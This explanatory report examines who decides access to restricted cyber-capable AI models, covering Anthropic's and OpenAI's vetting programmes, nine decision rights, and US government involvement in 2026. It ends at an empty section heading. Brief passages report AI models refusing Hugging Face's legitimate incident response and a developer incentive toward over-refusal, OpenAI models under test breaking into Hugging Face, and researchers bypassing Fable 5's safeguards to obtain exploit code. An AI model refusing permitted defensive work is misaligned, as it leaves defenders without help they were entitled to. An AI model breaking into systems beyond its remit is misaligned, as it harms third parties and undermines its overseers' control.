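# Who decides who may use restricted frontier AI models: developer control, multi-stakeholder governance and the move between them

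## Who can decide who uses a restricted AI model

A restricted access programme makes an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards, available only to approved users. In 2026 the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI ran such programmes, including Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The companies chose the users, and from June the US government took part in the choice. Executive Order 14409, a presidential directive, provides for a threshold of cyber capability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

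A power company that is wrongly denied access must defend itself without a tool that others have, while a careless approval can give an attacker the same tool. Similar disputes arose earlier over the internet's naming system, drug trial data and the data that social media companies hold. In those fields, the owner of the resource or the government that oversaw it gave some of the decisions to someone else.

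### Why developers restrict a model, and how

Suppose a model can find an unknown flaw in a web server's source code and write a program that exploits it. The server's maintainers want that program because it proves the flaw is real and shows how urgent the repair is. An intruder wants the same program and may type the same request, so a filter that looks only at the topic either blocks the maintainers or helps both. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), which the UK's AI Security Institute part-funded, calls topic-based refusal insufficient for this reason and proposes weighing each request along several dimensions of offensive and defensive value. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges that, as of June 2026, neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards both strong and precise enough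 to prevent misuse of the model's cyber capabilities. A developer that cannot distinguish defenders from intruders by their requests has to decide access based on who the users are.

Withholding the model from everyone would be simpler, but defenders would lose access too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), points out that allied defenders will need the same capabilities that justify restriction. In *Asymmetry by Design*, Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) proposed "differential access", which means giving defenders more or earlier access than attackers can get. Their think tank, IAPS, describes three approaches, which become stricter as the risk rises. "Promote Access" spreads low-risk capabilities widely, "Manage Access" combines controlled distribution with priority for certain defenders, and "Deny by Default"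 limits the riskiest capabilities to a select few.

Whether anyone can decide who uses a model depends on where it runs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, from closed models, which people can use only through a chat product or a programming interface. Nobody can run a restricted access programme for a model whose weights are already public.

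*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) gave an early account of why developers keep powerful models on servers. A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and a server lets the developer offer the tool without giving away the file. Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model cannot allow good uses while preventing bad ones, because a user with too little information cannot run the model at all, and a user with enough to run it can use it for any purpose. He cites DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Because its output was often offensive, the researchers released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found a substitute for the missing code online. Published information also spreads from one user to another, and the publisher cannot take it back.

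When a model runs on the developer's server, the developer can control its use in two ways. Some controls are technical, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are procedural. Staff check who applicants are and what they want before opening an account, then monitor the user's behaviour and close the account if necessary. Shevlane's early example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users accessed over the internet.

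Current programmes combine the two by using the procedural check to decide how far to relax the software controls. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers qualifying security professionals three tiers of access to its Claude models with "reduced blocking classifiers". A classifier here is an automatic filter that flags or stops risky exchanges. Users can also enrol through linked cloud accounts, which puts a second company between the developer and the user.

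Scholars had begun to study these choices as a separate subject before the 2026 programmes existed. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) define model access governance as deciding which groups get which styles of access to which aspects of a model, and under what circumstances. An "aspect" might be the weights or only the outputs, and a "style" might be asking questions or retraining. They warn that loose access spreads capabilities that nobody can recall, while tight access delays safety research and concentrates power over the technology. They acknowledge that evidence is thin, so much of the early work argues from theoretical risks and benefits. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from a May 2026 meeting at the British defence think tank, still describes arrangements as fragmented and largely dependent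 on private companies. That meeting dealt with outside evaluators who test models, not customers who want to use them.

Shevlane considered the complaint that keeping models on servers concentrates power in technology companies. He replied that it need not, since "decisions over access could be outsourced to other actors or regulated by governments." Arranging this is harder than proposing it, partly because "decisions over access" covers many separate powers.

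### Nine decision rights

A party that controls access completely holds nine rights. In practice different parties often hold different ones.

| Decision right | What its holder settles |
|---|---|
| Threshold for restriction | How dangerous a model must be before general release gives way to approval |
| Eligibility criteria | What kinds of applicant can qualify, and on what proof |
| Individual admission | Whether a particular applicant gets in |
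| Conditions of use | What an approved user may do, and which safeguards relax |
| Suspension | When a user loses access, and how quickly |
| Appeal | Who hears a complaint, and whether they can reverse the decision |
| Price | What access costs, and who gets it free or at a discount |
| Reporting | What users must disclose to the provider, and the provider to the public |
| Amendment of the rules | Who may change any of the above, and by what procedure |

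In a hypothetical case, a four-person firm in Lisbon that tests the control systems of water utilities applies to use a restricted model built by an American developer. A government agency set the threshold that triggered the restriction. An industry body wrote the eligibility criteria, which require proof of a contract with a utility, and the firm has one. The developer's staff handle admission and reject the firm because they cannot verify such a small company. The firm can complain only to the team that rejected it. If admitted, the firm would have used the model through a cloud company, which could have closed the account under its own terms, and would have paid a price set by the developer alone. The developer can also change the admission procedure at short notice.

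If the developer let the industry body decide admission, the firm might be admitted but still be unable to afford the price. An announcement that a company has "handed over" access decisions therefore means little unless readers know which rights it has transferred. The technology also doesn't determine how the holder of a right should use it. In its account of the 2026 programmes, the security publication Lawfare contrasts Anthropic, which restricted access to a small group, with OpenAI, which argued for broader distribution with graduated safeguards.

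### Four arrangements

Developer control means that the organisation that owns the model sets the access rules, applies them and can change them without needing anyone else's consent. It may still consult widely and publish everything.

Under government control, a public authority makes the final decision about who may use a model, by issuing licences, restricting exports or approving users one by one. The authority answers to courts and elected politicians, at least in a democracy, and can have information that a company cannot get. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues that the designers of current programmes lack a full view of the threats, while the government has classified intelligence.

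An industry body makes decisions on behalf of several companies, which usually fund it and appoint its leadership. If it writes and enforces rules for its members, it is a self-regulatory organisation, which a public regulator may or may not supervise. An industry body can restrain any single company, but it represents only companies.

The fourth arrangement, the multi-stakeholder institution, needs a more careful definition because so many organisations claim the label. *Multistakeholderism* (Raymond and DeNardis, 2015) sets two main conditions. Participants must come from at least two of four classes (states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society), and authority among them must be "polyarchic", meaning that procedural rules distribute it among several actors. Participants might each have one vote, or they might have different powers, as the branches of a government do.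 For example, one class might nominate board members and another hold a veto.

Industry associations and treaties between states fail the first condition because each involves only one class of actor. The second condition excludes hierarchy, in which one side commands and the other obeys. Raymond and DeNardis apply it to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Companies can pay to join, sit in its study groups and help draft technical standards, but only member states can amend its constitution or its treaties. They therefore classify the agency as mainly hierarchical, not multi-stakeholder.

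By the same reasoning, a developer that appoints an advisory council with no votes still decides alone, even if the council includes distinguished scientists, patient groups and security experts and the developer follows its advice every time. This arrangement is developer control and does not meet the definition of multi-stakeholder governance.

The two-class minimum is rather weak for access to AI models. A committee of developers and one government department would meet it, even with no place for applicants. The Global Commission on Internet Governance, quoted in Global Partners Digital's *New study published on multistakeholder governance*, set a stricter standard, under which affected parties can take part if they want to, yet "no single interest can unilaterally capture control". Multi-stakeholder governance of access, then, means that several classes of actor (companies, governments,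 civil society, technical experts, users) share decision-making power under agreed rules, so that no one class can decide alone. Listing users separately matters because many of them are also firms. The original scheme puts a hospital chain in the same class as the developer that refuses it access, though Raymond and DeNardis allow that firms might be divided further.

Real arrangements mix these types. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that no organisation controls every stage of frontier AI, from the computing hardware to the final use.

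### Three kinds of legitimacy

Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, treats legitimacy as a shared belief that people ought to comply with a decision even when it goes against their interests and they could easily evade it. Such a belief would give a refused applicant a reason to accept the refusal. The more a decision harms someone, the stronger the justification it needs, so whoever denies a hospital the best available defensive tool needs a strong justification.

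Scharpf distinguishes two sources of justification. Input legitimacy, "government by the people", rests on procedures that make decisions responsive to what the governed want. Output legitimacy, "government for the people", rests on decisions that solve common problems. Output legitimacy also requires protection against abuse, but Scharpf argues that each additional party with a veto makes both abuse and effective action harder. An access body would face this problem if it had to suspend a compromised account within the hour.

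In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the quality of the process between input and output: whether those who run it are competent and accountable, whether outsiders can see what they do, and whether it is open to the people it affects. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that good results can make up for little participation, and extensive participation for poor results, but that even an excellent process cannot make up for a lack of either. A bad process damages the legitimacy that comes from both participation and results. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured the Commission's achievements and gave opponents of the European Union an argument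 against it on democratic grounds.

Scharpf and Schmidt used these terms for a political union with elections, and the applicants to an AI programme are not an electorate. The terms still apply in a limited sense. People may accept an access body's authority because of who takes part in it (input), how it decides (throughput) or what results it produces (output).

### A yardstick

Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, proposed four criteria for judging internet bodies because classing them simply as "multi-stakeholder" or not was too crude, and bodies that were not very open had adopted the label. Access decisions need a similar set of separate criteria, several of which can be drawn from the works above. Kembery and colleagues want companies to publish the criteria by which they extend, withdraw or refuse access. *Sovereign by necessity?*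 objects to restriction "by unexplained administrative letter" because it leaves users guessing and drives them towards rival suppliers. Schmidt reports a common view among scholars that transparency does not amount to accountability unless a specific forum scrutinises what it reveals.

Readers can check any of the four arrangements for eight features, which concern who takes part and how the body decides. They can check each decision right separately, since a programme may explain its refusals but never its suspensions. Judging the output, meaning whether attackers stay out and defenders repair their systems faster, requires separate evidence.

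- Published criteria: applicants can read in advance what they must show, and outsiders can compare the text with the decisions.
- Reasons for decisions: the body tells each applicant why it refused, limited or ended access, with reference to the criteria.
- Conflict-of-interest rules: anyone with a commercial or political stake in a decision must declare it and stand aside.
- Seats with votes for those affected: users, and others who bear the consequences, help to make the decisions and do more than comment on them.
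- Appeal to someone else: people who had no part in the first decision can review it and overturn it.
- Funding that nobody can withdraw at will: no single funder can starve the body of money because it dislikes a ruling.
- Outside audit: an independent examiner regularly inspects the body's records and reports to someone with the power to act.
- Protection against unilateral rule changes: no single party, the founder included, can rewrite the rules or take back the powers it gave away.

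## Access programmes run by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic hand-picked the first users of its most capable cyber model and did not publish detailed entry requirements for that class of model until six months later. OpenAI takes applications but reserves its strongest tools for a subset of approved users. Under their published rules, both companies make almost every access decision themselves.

### Project Glasswing

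Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the announcement does not name them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits across the project. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

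In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Outsiders cannot check most of that total, because the software industry keeps flaws secret until users have had time to install fixes. Anthropic gave firmer figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical, so more than a third of those examined were either false or overrated.

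On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare that had few members in the first group. It chose the organisations based on how much damage an attack on their code could do. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not publish the new members' names or its estimation method, so a rejected utility could not tell how close it had come to being chosen.

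Later that month, Anthropic suspended the successor model Mythos 5 and its public counterpart Fable 5 for all users after a White House directive (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). By August, Anthropic was describing the growth of Glasswing as a collaboration with the US government (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

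### The Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered less capable models at a single level of access. The new version has three tiers, two of which are for people who attack systems with the owner's permission: penetration testers, who look for ways in, and red teams, who imitate a real adversary.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
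|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Teams authorised to attack critical systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Developing exploits and attack tools, authorised testing | Testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
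| Checks on identity | Photo ID for individuals, registration details for organisations | Registration details and proof of standing, such as an accreditation | As for Red Team Access, with an in-depth review involving the US government |
| Checks on purpose | A description of the work | Evidence of past work or a security programme, depending on the applicant | Proof of authority to test, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
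| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the cyber safeguards. Anthropic forbids some activities at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt.

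If the hypothetical Lisbon firm lacks a recognised accreditation, it can still apply for Red Team Access. It must show that it registered at least a year ago, advertises its testing services publicly and employs two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also provide a recent report, contract or client reference, and attest to controls such as staff background checks. Because the firm works for clients, it then needs a second approval for "external use". Anthropic warns that meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee admission.

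A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, and an applicant who asks for too high a tier can receive a lower one in the meantime. An earlier October version of Anthropic's programme page also listed reasons for refusal, including an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to share its access, and a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or police. Anthropic left this list out of the later version, and it did not promise in either version to tell applicants which factor had decided their case.

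Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The public rules do not mention notice, a hearing or an appeal, and an applicant reading them would not know whom to ask for a review. The separate programme terms that members accept may still provide for an appeal, and Anthropic could reconsider a case privately.

Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, the most demanding tier, and need no new approval for current models. They qualify through their earlier selection, for which Anthropic had published much less detailed criteria.

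### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI now runs its Trusted Access for Cyber programme under the product name Daybreak. By June 2026, OpenAI was vetting researchers and organisations for access to a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced vulnerability research and authorised attacks.

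At launch, Blue removed the automatic filters from the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol but left its trained refusals in place, while Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced attack techniques with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, but the gap is so wide that a researcher who needs such techniques gains almost nothing from Blue.

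Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Red is for organisations, with a few exceptions, and requires stronger verification. OpenAI may ask any applicant about their planned work. Its published criteria are looser than Anthropic's. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", but does not explain how it measures that ability.

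According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, some applicants can retry a failed verification, but if the account remains ineligible, support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Individuals can also lose access when they change their plan or security settings, and fixing the problem does not automatically restore it. In one case, OpenAI corrected a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised, and told their holders to reapply with no guarantee of success. OpenAI publishes no route to a reviewer outside the company. Its notices to individual users may offer some further review, but its public pages do not describe any.

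In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that a still smaller group of "alpha testers" would get GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions before Blue users did. OpenAI also announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported that the testers included the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

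Access then widened mostly through Red. According to OpenAI's later help pages, Red organisations can use Astra with fewer refusals, while Blue users get the same treatment only if their organisation also has Red approval. On 5 November OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised version of Astra that requires separate approval even for Red customers. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were already using it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. All three also got early access from Anthropic, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco as Glasswing launch partners and Mozilla as a tester of Mythos Preview.

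### Who holds the nine decision rights

The table takes the companies' published rules as they stand and leaves aside what a government could order them to do.

| Decision right | Anthropic's programmes | OpenAI's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for restriction | Anthropic | OpenAI, under its own framework |
| Eligibility criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Individual admission | Anthropic, with US government involvement for Specialized Access | OpenAI |
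| Conditions of use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Suspension | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Appeal | No appeal published; reapplication after seven days | No outside appeal published; support staff cannot override a verification decision |
| Price | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Reporting | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Amendment of the rules | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Customers partly decide who uses the tools inside their own organisation, since their administrators assign the seats. Cloud companies handle part of the delivery. Neither group can admit an applicant the developer has refused.

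Anthropic describes the review of Specialized Access applicants as "in collaboration with the US government" but does not explain who decides if the two disagree. The company shares control over admission if officials can block an applicant, but not if they can only advise.

A developer that sets the price of access also decides who pays less. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

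Users must disclose much more than developers. Users supply identity documents, evidence of their work and, in most cases, data about how they use the models, while developers decide what to tell the public. Anthropic promised at launch to report on Glasswing within 90 days and did so in May, with detailed figures on software flaws. Neither company's programme pages give the number of applications, refusals or suspensions, so outsiders cannot tell whether small or foreign applicants fail more often.

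A developer can easily change the rules, as Anthropic did when it removed its list of refusal factors. The published rules of Anthropic and OpenAI do not require either company to consult members first.

### The independent body that Anthropic suggested

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it wrote that, in the medium term, an independent third-party body "might be the ideal home for continued work on these large-scale cybersecurity projects". The body would bring together private and public organisations.

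The sentence refers to work on cybersecurity projects, which could mean finding flaws, coordinating repairs or writing guidance. It does not cover who may use the model, though people could easily read it as an offer to give up control of access. A body could do all of that work while Anthropic went on choosing every user. The wording is also tentative, with no date, funding or list of powers.

Anthropic did not return to the idea in its announcements of May, June, August and October, but it did take two steps that fit the narrow reading. It formed a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that helps maintainers process bug reports, and it discussed with third parties how to review and repair more open-source flaws. Neither step gave anyone else the right to decide who gets access.

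### A study of academic access programmes

Developers also offer ordinary models to universities, usually as free credits or accounts. These schemes carry less risk than a cyber programme, but they show which parts of an access decision providers tend to write down. For *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) saved the public documents of 15 such pathways on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met her criteria. Frontier developers ran six of the ten, a public agency ran one, and universities or consortia ran three. She excluded three pathways because their deadlines had passed and two because their pages did not explicitly cover AI.

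Nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether recipients used the award or achieved anything with it. Between five and seven did not state who was liable for use of the award. In eight or nine, the public terms did not establish that a researcher who received the award could begin the intended work without further action by the university.

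Lavinda had expected to find many hidden requirements for admission but found only three across all ten programmes. She instead identified what she calls an "authorization gap" between receiving an award and having permission to use it. As an example, she describes asking a US university for permission to use a 25-seat workspace she had won. After 18 days she had received only an automated ticket. She uses the case to show how the gap can arise and makes no claim about how common it is.

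Lavinda's results include ranges because two separate AI-assisted passes classified the documents with the same codebook, and she reports both results where they differ rather than forcing a consensus. The passes agreed fully on the types of institution admitted and on the length of access. They agreed on whether an award led directly to use for only five of the ten programmes, a Cohen's kappa of 0.275 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Kappa for the number of eligibility conditions was 0.231, because one pass counted 54 and the other 37. Even full agreement shows only that the passes were consistent, since two models can misclassify a sentence in the same way.

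None of her ten coding categories covers suspension or appeal, so the study cannot show how academic programmes handle either. But its main finding resembles a pattern in the cyber programmes' published rules, which explain how to get access in far more detail than what happens when something goes wrong.

### Arguments about developer control

Speed is an advantage of developer control. Anthropic went from about 50 partners to about 200 in eight weeks, and a company that detects misuse can close an account without convening a committee. A shared institution would probably take longer to set up and to act, although developers have backlogs too, such as the overdue Red Team reviews. Speed also matters less for some rights than for others. A developer could suspend a suspicious account at once and let outsiders hear the appeal a week later.

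A developer also knows its model better than anyone else. OpenAI's tests showed that removing the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no difference to advanced requests. An outside body without that information might have granted Blue access in the belief that this gave researchers what they needed. But a developer can share such results, and OpenAI published these. Outside bodies can also run their own tests, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview. And knowing a model well does little to help a developer judge whether a foreign power company is trustworthy. Anthropic involves the US government in the tier where that judgement matters most.

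A third argument is that a developer has reason to choose users carefully, because it will take much of the blame if an approved user attacks a hospital with its relaxed model. An outside body might take risks for which others would be blamed. But the same incentive encourages a developer to refuse too often, because the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the defender who was refused. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini recounts that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response and, when they refused, turned to an open-source Chinese model. That refusal came from a safeguard rather than a rejected application, but a team that reviews applications has the same incentive to be cautious.

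Critics first point to the developers' financial interest in selective access. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and described selective access as a way for both developers to earn revenue from dangerous capabilities while they consider going public. According to Forlini, OpenAI regards cyber defence sales as a critical source of income. The choice of partners also affects competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms that may lack the same tools, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their own cloud services.

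The companies can answer that they give away a lot of access and that, under OpenAI's rules, no purchase guarantees admission. Anthropic's stated test in June was how many people an attack could harm, which does not depend on what a partner spends. None of this reporting shows that either company sold a place. But neither programme's public rules bar commercial staff from admission decisions, and OpenAI tells organisations to confirm their eligibility with their account team. If a customer is approved and its competitor is rejected, the competitor has to rely on the developer's assurance that sales played no part.

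The treatment of open-source maintainers is harder to defend, at least in the first months. Many are volunteers whose code runs inside the products of much richer companies. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and individual maintainers could apply through a separate scheme. But in June Anthropic still listed maintainers of critical open-source software among the groups it would prioritise in future expansions. Meanwhile, maintainers were receiving reports of flaws the model had found, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not fix them fast enough. By 22 May Anthropic had disclosed an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

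The repair count was low partly because many of the reports were recent. Anthropic has since done more for open-source maintainers. It had donated $4 million to open-source security organisations at launch, and in August it added a fund of $35 million in credits. Since October, individual maintainers with a paid plan have been able to apply for Defense Access. But credits do not give volunteers more time, and maintainers have no vote on how Anthropic spends the fund or how quickly it sends them reports.

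The remaining criticism is that nobody outside the companies can correct a bad decision. In effect, OpenAI replies by admitting more people. Its cybersecurity action plan argues that resilience requires both work through democratic institutions and broader access to defensive tools. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI counts "thousands" of security professionals in Daybreak. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of users will eventually need such capabilities. Admitting more people leaves fewer with reason to complain, but it does not help those who are still excluded or whose access is too limited. The Vanguard USA also relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers think Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can strip the guardrails from open-weight models.

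Competition offers some protection, because an applicant whom Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI. This works best for a well-known firm that one company has misjudged. If the Lisbon testers cannot prove who they are, they will probably have the same problem at both companies.

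## The US government's part in choosing who gets access

In June 2026, the US government began to share in decisions about access that Anthropic and OpenAI had been making alone. For more than two weeks, it stopped Anthropic from serving foreign users, and it helped decide who could try new models first. Applicants gained little from the change, because the government has not published its criteria and gives them no vote and no known way to appeal.

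### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models count as covered frontier models. The director consults other officials and relies on classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. Agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not know in advance whether its next model will qualify.

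The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to select those partners. The order does not define a trusted partner or specify who decides if a developer and an official disagree about one.

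A further clause bars reading these provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, dismissed the clause and called the system mandatory in practice, though it welcomed the cut from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30. The clause applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and the order leaves intact any power that agencies hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

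### The directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs an export licence. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the restriction covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

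Accounts differ on how long the controls lasted, mainly because they count different things. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives 19 days to 30 June, which is correct only if the first and last days are both included.

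Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

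Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but an outside expert, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, agreed with it. He reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those other public models already posed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The government may have had other evidence, though Anthropic received only a verbal account at first. To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

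Before lifting the controls, the government restored access for some users. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners", listed in an annex, could use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The list covered more than 100 American companies and institutions, but the public did not learn which ones (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

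Anthropic still did not have sole say over access after the controls ended. On 30 June the company was still coordinating with the government over when other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, could use Mythos 5. It also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and Anthropic staff to help test them.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a limited preview on 26 June. The National quotes OpenAI describing the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that there were roughly 20 of them and that the administration had approved them. OpenAI's wording could mean only that it sent officials a list, whereas approval implies that officials could reject a name.

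OpenAI did not think GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in the release, crossed the company's own risk threshold. It objected to making "this kind of government access process" the long-term default, but went along with it as the fastest route to a wide release. The administration cleared the wide release on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This time officials had used no export control, and OpenAI had complied with a request made two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

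On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use new frontier models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom expected Glasswing and Daybreak to need explicit government approval for their partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

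The denial is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when Anthropic could not lawfully give Mythos 5 to foreign users without a licence and the Commerce Secretary wrote the list of exemptions himself. It is more plausible as a description of the written rules, since the framework is voluntary and OpenAI agreed to its preview. But CNBC's prediction about future partners relies on a single anonymous source, and in the rules they later published, the developers mention government involvement in admissions only for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier.

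### Gold Eagle

The same week, the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. It is meant to reduce the duplicated work that may occur when several organisations unknowingly scan the same code. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that outside parties submit flaws through an intake platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build. Staff check that the flaws are real, then engineers from industry and government decide which matter most and work on repairs. The Treasury runs the clearinghouse, with help from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security.

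The order does not give the Gold Eagle clearinghouse the power to decide who may use a model, and CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* mentions no such power in its account of the official briefing. The claim that Gold Eagle controls access comes from one anonymous source in CNBC's report, who expected it to put the White House in charge of approving companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, then presented Gold Eagle as how the government had taken over these decisions. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, said elsewhere that Gold Eagle finds flaws, while the framework determines which models the government reviews.

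Gold Eagle itself uses restricted models such as Mythos to look for flaws, which may have encouraged the confusion. So may the June order, which separately directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. A future administration could combine these tasks, but there is no public record that Gold Eagle has granted or refused anyone access.

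### An unpublished framework and an unexplained list

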